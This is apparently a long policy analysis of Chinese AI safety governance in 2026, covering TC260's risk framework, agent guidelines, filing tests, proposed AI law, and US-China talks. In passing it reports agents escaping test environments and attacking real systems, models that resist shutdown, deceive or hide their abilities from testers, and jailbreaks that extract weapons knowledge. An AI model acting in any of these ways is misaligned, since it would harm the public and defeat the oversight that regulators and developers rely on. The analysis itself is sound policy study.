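TC260 has not yet finished a formal standard for grading risks. It invited organisations to help write one ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework. A year later the grading principles reappeared as an appendix to version 3.0, which suggests that the standard needed more work. If TC260 finishes it, regulators for fields such as health and finance could adapt it to their own rules. Binding rules could then come to cover catastrophic risks, provided that the standard treats dangerous abilities as a reason for a high grade even when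 few people use the model.

Some of the delay has a good technical reason, since researchers in every country are still working out how to test whether a model would deceive them, while anyone can check whether a video has a label. That reason is much weaker for weapons data. Developers already have to check thousands of items of training data for banned content before they file a chatbot, and TC260 could have added instructions for making nerve gas to that check. It has recommended excluding such data since 2024 but has not made the exclusion part of the test.

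### The guidelines on AI agents

In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint opinions on AI agents. The three agencies want developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from the damage. They also want users to have the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The Straits Times reports that the agencies list "operational loss of control" among the security risks, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities.

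The guidelines are the closest the framework's concern with control has come to government policy. The Straits Times describes them as requirements, but they are ministerial opinions, which do not legally bind developers. They also seem to address mainly everyday risks, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. However, an agent that people can interrupt in those cases is also easier to interrupt when it does something more harmful.

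The longest appendix in version 3.0 of TC260's framework covers how to manage the risks of agents. The main text discusses agents that misuse their permissions, misunderstand their goals or attack other systems without being told to. Wen attributes the new emphasis on agents to the fact that models can now carry out tasks, so their mistakes have effects outside the computer.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

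In July 2026, a research centre under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Value alignment means training a model to follow intended values, which in China would probably include official socialist values.

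The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, just as the chatbot filing test does. The research centre has therefore probably adopted the same list, which includes neither weapons nor loss of control. The methods would be better than the filing test's, however. Testers would combine automated stress tests with human checks and would try jailbreaks, which the filing test leaves out. Such a benchmark could make models harder to misuse in general, even if it had no questions about pathogens.

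### The slow progress of an AI law

A general AI law could give regulators powers that a framework can't. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer and didn't treat it as urgent, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Official interest has since grown again. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation, and in November the NDRC promised faster work on a basic law. *AI Safety in China* reported on new drafts by experts between those two statements, but there is still no official text.

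The boldest proposal comes from Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led an earlier expert draft. He wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses an extreme risk. He calls this a "safety valve" and would add it after a comprehensive law passes, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, and he cites leading scientists who fear that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival.

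Chinese regulators now lack a clear legal basis for stopping a model because of what it might do, and Zhou's proposal addresses that gap. Unlike the filing procedure, the proposal would also apply during development. But Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States have government institutes that test advanced models. China's declared counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and calls it a "research network", which is more accurate than "association". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing organisations,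 with a phone number and address at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The association's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under MIIT, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The latter has done little work on AI and may be there to represent industry. The association's best-known figures are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

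The association represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It has no regulatory power, and Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would test models itself. Some of its members do run tests, for example on whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Shanghai AI Laboratory has also developed its own framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for frontier risks.

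The government's exact relationship with the association is unclear. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim of official support credible but think this support comes mostly from China's wish to take part in global discussions. They also see the launch as a victory for experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. Those experts now have a better platform, and senior officials listen to some of them. Lee is less optimistic and finds that China's frontier-risk community has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

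Even the association's diplomatic role may shrink. Geopolitechs expects the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China is promoting, to replace the association as the main channel for AI safety abroad. Framework 3.0 names that organization as a platform for global cooperation.

### Diplomacy or domestic policy

China's diplomats use the framework in their work. Version 1.0 was presented as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and every version has an official English text. On 15 September 2026, a day after the release of 3.0, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk of AI helping someone make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the new framework but gave no assessment, according to Yicai. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 also warn that certain countries use export controls to disrupt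 AI supply chains.

China's strongest language about restraint also tends to appear in papers for an international audience. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed emergency procedures under the United Nations that could include suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. AI Safety in China observed that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. The same month, the State Council's information office warned about AI and dangerous chemicals in an arms control white paper, but the paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats didn't mention AI.

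Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the framework is mainly for domestic use. TC260 released version 2.0 at China's Cybersecurity Week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. At the UN, China promoted a plan for spreading AI through the economy. The framework's first version had also led to domestic standards within months, which a purely diplomatic text would not have done.

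They are right about the framework as a whole, but their best evidence is the labelling rules, which suit the CAC's older interest in controlling content. The passages on weapons and loss of control have had no comparable effect within China, so diplomacy remains the better explanation for them. The main evidence against that explanation is the agent guidelines, which the ministries addressed to Chinese developers and had little to gain from abroad.

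Leaders may also mean something different from the experts when they use the same words. In July 2026, Xi spoke of AI's "inherent and secondary risks", which is close to the framework's terms. DigiChina doubts that this phrase reflects the international safety community's concern about AI with goals of its own. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker describes a government that has raised AI safety for discussion but hasn't decided its position. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* finds that Chinese experts and companies still focus mainly on matters such as chip restrictions, filing and content compliance.

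### How urgent officials think the danger is

CAICT, the institute under the industry ministry, was unusually frank about how it ranks AI risks in a 58-page report of November 2025. It ranked them by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. It gave high priority to dangerous problems that already occur in current systems. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries because they are common but less severe. Loss of control over a future general AI received medium to low priority because CAICT considered it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term.

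This is a normal way to rank risks, and CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It works less well when the harm could be irreversible, because there may be little time left to act once the likelihood is obviously high. CAICT has shown a similar preference for present problems in its own testing. Its safety benchmark has included categories such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the newsletter ChinAI found that the results CAICT published in early 2025 covered only hallucination.

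The CAC sounded more worried nine months after CAICT's report. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity bureau, listed five challenges for AI safety, according to 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The second was that "extreme loss-of-control risk" had begun to appear. She cited recent cases in which agents had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems, and said the danger needed close attention. She also mentioned that AI makes it easier to enter fields such as biology and genetics, but she treated this as a matter of research ethics and didn't mention weapons. Her fifth challenge was the "technological hegemony" of certain unnamed countries, which she accused of smearing other countries' technology with false test reports on AI models.

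Such incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control, but they undermine CAICT's reason for waiting. Its ranking gives high priority to severe risks that already appear in current systems, and the CAC itself reports that agents have now escaped from tests and attacked real targets.

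## Beijing's response to calls to slow frontier AI in 2026

In September 2026 the Chinese government dismissed a call for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI, made by the head of an American company who also wanted to keep China behind. Chinese leaders were still willing to discuss the risks. Xi Jinping said in July that AI must always stay under human control, and in September China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither the statement nor the channel limits what either country may build. It is hard to know whether China would accept such a limit, because the US government has not offered one.

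### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In his keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also spoke of the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xi's use of the phrase makes it safer for Chinese officials to work on loss of control, even if he meant something milder by it than AI safety researchers do.

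Safety was the second of Xi's four points, after growth. On growth, he urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity", encourage open source and use AI across the economy. On safety, he also complained about countries that overstretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. He named no country, but he was presumably referring to American chip controls. He wanted AI to gallop like a fine horse, "with both speed and stability", which is hard to reconcile with a pause.

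Xi did not explain how people could keep control of a model that anyone can download. Moonshot had announced such a model, Kimi K3, the day before. Chen and Gu later celebrated it in the Global Times as the world's largest open-source model, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

### What the World AI Cooperation Organization is for

At the conference, governments signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. It is based in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), presents it as an answer to the developing countries of the "Global South" and a way to promote both the development and the governance of AI. Xi also announced Chinese aid for the next five years:

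- 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for people from developing countries
- AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union
- an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries

The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand praised the organisation, as did the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. By September, Singapore was considering an invitation to join.

The ministry does not mention any power to inspect laboratories or limit model training. The organisation could still become a place to negotiate common standards, but its main appeal seems to be access to technology. An analyst at the conference told Fortune (2026) that Xi's speech presented China as a reliable partner for developing countries, and that China would not let America monopolise AI. Limits on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States, and they are unlikely to be agreed in an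 organisation that attracts members as an alternative to American dominance.

### The exchange over Anthropic's proposal

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September arguing for slowing frontier AI worldwide. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months if researchers did not slow down. He wrote that this "global pacing" would require China's cooperation. But *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he also called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) reports that one of his stated goals was to keep the lead of democracies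 over autocracies "as large as possible".

The state-run Global Times attacked the essay in an editorial the next day. It treated the proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. The newspaper's editorials stay close to the Party's line, but they often use harsher language than diplomats do and don't commit the government to anything.

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, gave the official response on 14 September when asked at a press conference. He said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. As Castillo and Chan report his remarks, Guo objected to the rivalry in Amodei's essay, made no counter-offer, and did not dispute that AI could escape human control.

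Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in a government outlet on 13 September calling for much stronger AI security. According to The Straits Times, he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to the computer systems that China's essential services depend on. The article was probably not a reply to Amodei's essay, which had appeared only a day earlier, although news reports covered it alongside the row over that essay.

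A minister's article is better evidence of official thinking than a newspaper editorial. But Chen was worried that attackers could use foreign models against China. The natural remedy for that is better defence, and perhaps a Chinese model as good as Mythos. His article therefore shows that a powerful ministry takes dangerous capabilities seriously, but not that it wants Chinese companies to hold them back.

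China's official experts agreed with more of Amodei's diagnosis than these answers suggest. On the day Guo spoke, TC260 published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which warns about models that resist shutdown. The researcher Gabriel Wagner said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International.

China also lost nothing when Guo dismissed a private company's proposal, because President Donald Trump had already played down the idea of a slowdown. On 13 September, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". That month he also called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax".

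### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, mid-May | Agreement to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance | What it would cover |
| Washington, 24 September | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Who staffs the channel and what follows an alert |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary | How either side would apply this |

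Economic negotiators did much of the preparation. Chinese and American officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). They did so during trade consultations that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Because AI risk is being discussed alongside tariffs, the two governments could exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, but any trade dispute could also disrupt the AI talks.

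The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, not just for machines far cleverer than people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI". The discrepancy is harmless, but it is a reason for caution when only one side describes an agreement.

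China's account of the September meeting emphasised misuse. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. It is easier for them to cooperate against criminals than on the pace of development, because neither country has to give up anything it wants.

The incident channel could help if an agent escaped from a laboratory and began attacking computers in the other country. Thorbecke points out that it works only after something has gone wrong, and only if someone answers. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese spy balloon, Beijing declined a call from the Pentagon on an existing crisis line. Thorbecke would add direct exchanges between companies and researchers, who may understand a technical fault sooner than their governments. In mid-November, public statements still did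 not specify who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, offered a more promising idea. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could help China in particular, since its filing test for chatbots does not cover dangerous capabilities. But Bessent did not suggest that either government would have to block a model that did badly in testing.

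In Shenzhen, Xi again asked for cooperation on safety. Trump again declined to accept binding commitments and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

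If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes beyond one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. It also fits what Chinese diplomats were saying, including China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, Sun Lei, who in September urged caution with military AI to avoid an arms race. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding would restrict how armies use AI but not which models companies can train.

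It is unclear whether the AI dialogue the two governments had promised for November took place separately from the summit. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Warnings from Chinese executives and scientists

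Some prominent people in China have warned about advanced AI, but they disagree about how to respond. Eric Xu of Huawei acknowledged the need for balance but thinks Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they feel the risks themselves, according to Thorbecke, who takes the quotation from Reuters. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit from faster development.

In a paper he co-wrote on "untrustworthy" agents, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek warned about the reliability of current systems. That warning could support more testing or better engineering, and Thorbecke does not report that Liang called for slower development.

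Scientists have been blunter, and *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of their statements. The memo is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. The computer scientist Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". He asked for more attention to "existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival).

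Zeng Yi, who studies AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. That year he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and that it could take decades to give a superintelligence practical reasons to protect people. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe. Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, complained on the same panel that international agreements on AI were "fragmented". He was asking for better coordination, a much smaller request than a pause.

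Yao, Zeng and Xue all help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which advises the government but is not a regulator. Officials could easily have silenced them if the subject were unwelcome. The government's tolerance shows that people in China may discuss extinction risk in public, but not that anyone in power has accepted Zeng's conclusion.

### Is China open to an agreement?

MIRI thinks the Chinese government wants to coordinate with other countries on AI and has signalled this since at least 2017. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Premier Li Qiang asked in July 2025 for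 a global AI framework as soon as possible.

Most of these statements come from speeches to foreign audiences, where promises are easy to make. The memo also quotes Xi's July remarks about loss of control but omits his call to speed up innovation and his complaint about national security. Still, Chinese leaders have repeated the message for years under different American presidents, so they would find it awkward to refuse outright if Washington proposed real limits.

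Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia expects Beijing to reject any pause designed by American companies. He said in The News International that China is "definitely not receptive" to such a pause because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and has spent years narrowing the gap. In state media, Chen and Gu similarly describe "strength at home" as the foundation for China's role in AI governance, with Kimi K3 as an example. On this view, China should catch up before it negotiates.

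If MIRI is right, China should respond to a serious American offer with its own proposals, such as shared danger thresholds or a way to verify that both sides comply, and should be willing to turn its language about human control into binding domestic rules. Su's view instead implies that Chinese officials will keep taking part in dialogues and hotlines but avoid any limit on training while Chinese companies are behind.

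Events up to early December fit both predictions, because the two governments have so far agreed only to measures that demand little of either. Xi's appeals for cooperation also carried little risk, since he could expect Trump to reject global rules. The governments' response to an AI accident might reveal more than another summit would. Su thinks China's centralised authority could help it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States, but Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control.

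### How chip controls change the incentive

If China's government cares about its relative position, being behind is a good reason to reject a freeze on training new models, but it might welcome a ceiling on their capabilities. If American developers were six months ahead and both countries stopped training new models today, China would stay six months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If they instead agreed on a ceiling at today's American level, Chinese developers could keep working until they reached it, and the gap would close.

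Amodei's proposal looked worse to Beijing than a freeze, because he wanted democracies to have the largest possible lead. The News International reports that some analysts already regard the chip controls as a slowdown that the United States has forced on China alone. Chinese officials who share this view have little reason to trust a second slowdown from the United States.

The export controls on chips also give the United States something to trade. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they might value a promise of better chips more than the right to train without limits. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them as they tried to build their own supply, and were probably many years behind. If they succeed in building that supply, the American offer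 will lose its value.

Washington is moving away from such a bargain. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials make the same argument about Mythos, and each government can cite the other's models as a reason not to slow down.

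## Could the content rules be used against catastrophic risk?

China could probably add tests for dangerous capabilities to its chatbot filing procedure quite quickly, and developers would probably comply. The tests might catch a public chatbot that readily explains how to make a weapon. They would do little about a model that is dangerous inside its developer's laboratory or that performs below its real ability when tested. It is also unclear how much the government wants such tests.

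The case for using the content rules in this way runs as follows:

1. Officials already examine chatbots before the public may use them, and can keep them offline.
2. Developers do what the officials ask.
3. The CAC, which runs the procedure, and TC260, which writes its tests, now also warn about weapons and loss of control.
4. They could therefore add dangerous-capability tests to a working system without waiting for a new agency.

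After Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Kendra Schaefer predicted in DigiChina that China would test AI models' capabilities more before release and set stricter rules on what developers may release. The export controls drafted in October included no capability tests.

### Review begins at public release

The filing procedure gives officials a veto over services for the mainland public, but companies can train a model and use it internally without filing. Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models by January 2024, and regulators had approved only about 40 of them, according to a count by Baidu's founder, Robin Li, cited in Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Many of the others were presumably waiting for approval or not meant for the public, so their makers may not have broken any rule.

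A dangerous model can do harm before release, as the escaped OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The local governments of Shenzhen and Shanghai passed AI laws in 2022 that require high-risk applications to be assessed in advance, but neither law explains how to decide which applications are high-risk. Zhang finds that such provisions often seem to be superficial formalities.

### What developers would comply with

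Technology companies in China have a long record of obeying orders about content. In 2018 app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, and the authorities made the company add human oversight to its algorithms. In February 2023 the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. That summer Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

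Leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own, Alvin Wang Graylin found when he talked to developers at the 2026 World AI Conference for *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert reports. Such labs would put their models through a capability test if the rules required one, but they would have little reason to look for dangers the test didn't cover.

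The result of a capability test also depends on how hard the tester tries. A developer who types in a few simple questions will find less than one who spends weeks, and a lot of computing power, trying to draw out everything a model can do. An official can quickly see whether a chatbot's answer about Tibet is acceptable, but can't easily see whether the developer tested hard enough. Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American chip controls make labs more likely to skimp on testing. They have an interest in saying this because they want those chips, but thorough testing is expensive.

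### Who could examine the models

The CAC's examiners have experience with forbidden speech, but that is little help in judging whether a laboratory protocol would work. Others in China know more about dangerous capabilities. In Graylin and colleagues' collection, Paul Triolo singles out Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models and runs the evaluation platform OpenCompass. The industry ministry's institute CAICT has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

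Concordia AI also has its own monitoring platform. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

China has the expertise, but its experts lack power over the AI companies. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops models that compete with theirs, which makes it an awkward choice as their examiner.

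For now, China relies on developers to find and report dangers themselves. Its rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. They depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI law in Beijing, discussed this in an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

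### Bad answers and hidden capabilities

TC260 can write a test quickly. It published its first chatbot test about six months after the Interim Measures took effect. But Sheehan and Singer point out that the science of measuring catastrophic risks is immature everywhere.

The current pass marks would be far too low for questions about weapons. Suppose a model gives useful help with a weapon in one of every 200 attempts, and each attempt is independent. On a test of 300 questions it should refuse, it would answer one or two on average, and the standard allows 15. It would have about a 22 percent chance of refusing all 300, but someone who then asked it 1,000 times would get about five useful answers.

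A stricter pass mark would still not catch a model that hides its abilities, a problem TC260's own framework raises. Examiners might need to examine the model's internal workings to detect this, and the filing procedure does not provide for such an examination.

TC260 has been slow to write these dangers into its practical standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that new AI emergency response guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly. Concordia regards TC260's newer working group on AI safety as a sign that the issue now has higher priority, which might speed up the work.

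Even a good test is of little use once a developer has published the weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is nearly as good at hacking as American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In August 2026 Z.ai presented it as a tool for defenders, but acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the weights once they were published. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. They were public by October. A Chinese developer therefore held back a capable model for a time because of a danger unrelated to politics, although no published rule required it to.

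### Whether regulators give way to growth

Sceptics doubt that officials want to restrain the industry at all. Angela Huyue Zhang argued in 2024 that China's AI laws do little to protect the public and serve largely to signal support for the industry. Eleven companies received approval on 31 August 2023, only two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. In November 2023 a Beijing court granted copyright in an AI-generated image, and the presiding judge said this would encourage people to use AI creatively.

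Zhang thinks the Chinese government lacks a strong commitment to strict regulation because it makes AI policy, supplies companies with data and buys their products, in addition to having a conflict of interest as a shareholder. She expects delay to cause trouble, because Chinese officials can act forcefully in a crisis but, in her view, often act so late that the damage is hard to reverse. Her examples are Covid-19 and the energy crisis of 2021.

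Zhang Linghan sees regulators' habit of waiting for concrete problems as a strength. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), she describes how it lets them respond quickly with narrow rules.

Some of Angela Huyue Zhang's evidence is out of date. She wrote that the authorities had not yet used these laws to hold AI companies accountable for infringements, but they have since penalised even ByteDance. Her own account of the 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies shows that Beijing will sometimes hurt a profitable industry. The crackdown frightened investors and discouraged new companies. Regulators have been lenient towards AI developers so far, but they could become much stricter if the leadership saw a threat to its authority.

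Graylin doubts that leaders see AI escaping human control as such a threat. His contacts close to the regulators described "safety" as security and control of information. He expects foreign proposals about loss of control to fail, and thinks cooperation against criminals who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks is more realistic.

Kristy Loke, another contributor to that collection, is more optimistic. She points out that models as strong as Kimi K3 appeared while the content rules were in force, so China has managed to govern AI and develop it at the same time. For open models, she expects officials to prohibit clear misuse and keep exploring pre-release tests. Capability rules might burden the industry more than content rules have, since a company can usually fix a bad political answer but might have to delay or weaken a dangerous model.

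### A party that fears losing control

The best reply to the sceptics is that the Communist Party does care most about its own power and tolerates no rival, which gives it a selfish reason to fear a machine that nobody controls. Sheehan and Singer list among the Party's fears that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control", but they still expect political content to remain the priority.

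Some official writing addresses both social stability and catastrophic risk. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote a commentary for the CAC's website on version 2.0 of TC260's framework. According to China Daily, he described the framework's aim as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. An official who cares only about national security and social stability could still support tests for threats to human survival.

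But leaders can want to control AI without wanting to delay it. They may believe that their engineers can control a powerful model, or that falling behind the United States is more dangerous. Rebecca Arcesati notes in DigiChina that "controllability" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a shift in attitude as Chinese models approach the frontier, though the requirements on the models remain modest.

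The leaders would also have to hear about a danger in time. Zhang describes a chronic lack of information in China's regulatory hierarchy, and an official whose career depends on a local AI company has little reason to report that its model is dangerous.

Experts may be able to reach the CAC more easily through the World Internet Conference. Concordia thinks the conference's 2025 proposal on halting dangerous models could influence the regulator because the two organizations have close ties.

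### How demand for political control promotes AI

A government that fears losing control may also respond by buying more AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether this happened with facial recognition in China. They combined reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records and the software registrations of 7,837 companies.

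Police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest in their prefecture (an area usually centred on a city). A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of variation, was followed by a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as fast local growth, might have caused both, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

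The purchases also seem to have reduced later unrest. Where security agencies had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. The estimate of a quarter is less certain than the results on purchases, and places that bought more may have differed in other ways.

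The companies benefited too. A typical company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, in the two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest. Some of these products were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers found no sign of harm to companies without contracts.

The study by Beraja and colleagues is weak evidence about chatbots. They counted new products, which are mostly small advances, and their data come from before ChatGPT. Security contracts also bring a company money and police data, whereas content rules mostly bring it extra work. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that repression is the main cause of China's success in AI, but their study does show that political control and AI development can strengthen each other. The Party's fear of losing power could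 therefore lead it to fund a powerful model as easily as to stop one.

### A dangerous successor to a filed chatbot

Suppose a Chinese company has filed a chatbot with regulators and is preparing a much stronger successor, which needs its own filing. Three months before launch, the company's testers find that the new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. The table shows who could act at each stage.

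| Stage | Authority | Provision | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and internal tests | No agency with a clear power to stop the work | Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which places no duty on the company | The model, and any copy that someone steals |
| Filing before public launch | CAC and its provincial office | Article 17 of the Interim Measures, on security assessments | Use inside the company, and services only for foreigners |
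| Publishing the weights abroad | Ministry of Commerce | Export registration if the technology is listed; an automatic licence for restricted models under the October draft | Copies that people have downloaded |
| After public launch | CAC | The duty to stop illegal output, and penalties in the Cybersecurity Law | Instructions that users already have |

The danger is greatest during training and internal tests, when the law is weakest. CAC officials might cite Article 20, but legal commentary also connects it with more ordinary harms. In a newspaper article that appears in English in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, law professor Zou Xuegeng gives the example of fraud with cloned faces and voices. He stresses that the law does not treat AI simply as a risk to contain. The State Council could provide firmer grounds by issuing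 its own order, perhaps within days.

The CAC would have much more power once the company applied to file the model. Its examiners could treat help with a pathogen as a threat to national security and reject the model. The company would then train the model to decline such questions and apply again. The new version might well pass with its knowledge of pathogens intact, and a user could still extract that knowledge with a good jailbreak.

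If the company published the weights instead, the filing procedure would not apply. To stop the release, the commerce ministry would have to abandon the draft's automatic licence.

Regardless of the law, a phone call from a senior official would probably be enough at any stage before release. But the official would first have to know about the test result, and the company has no clear duty to report it.
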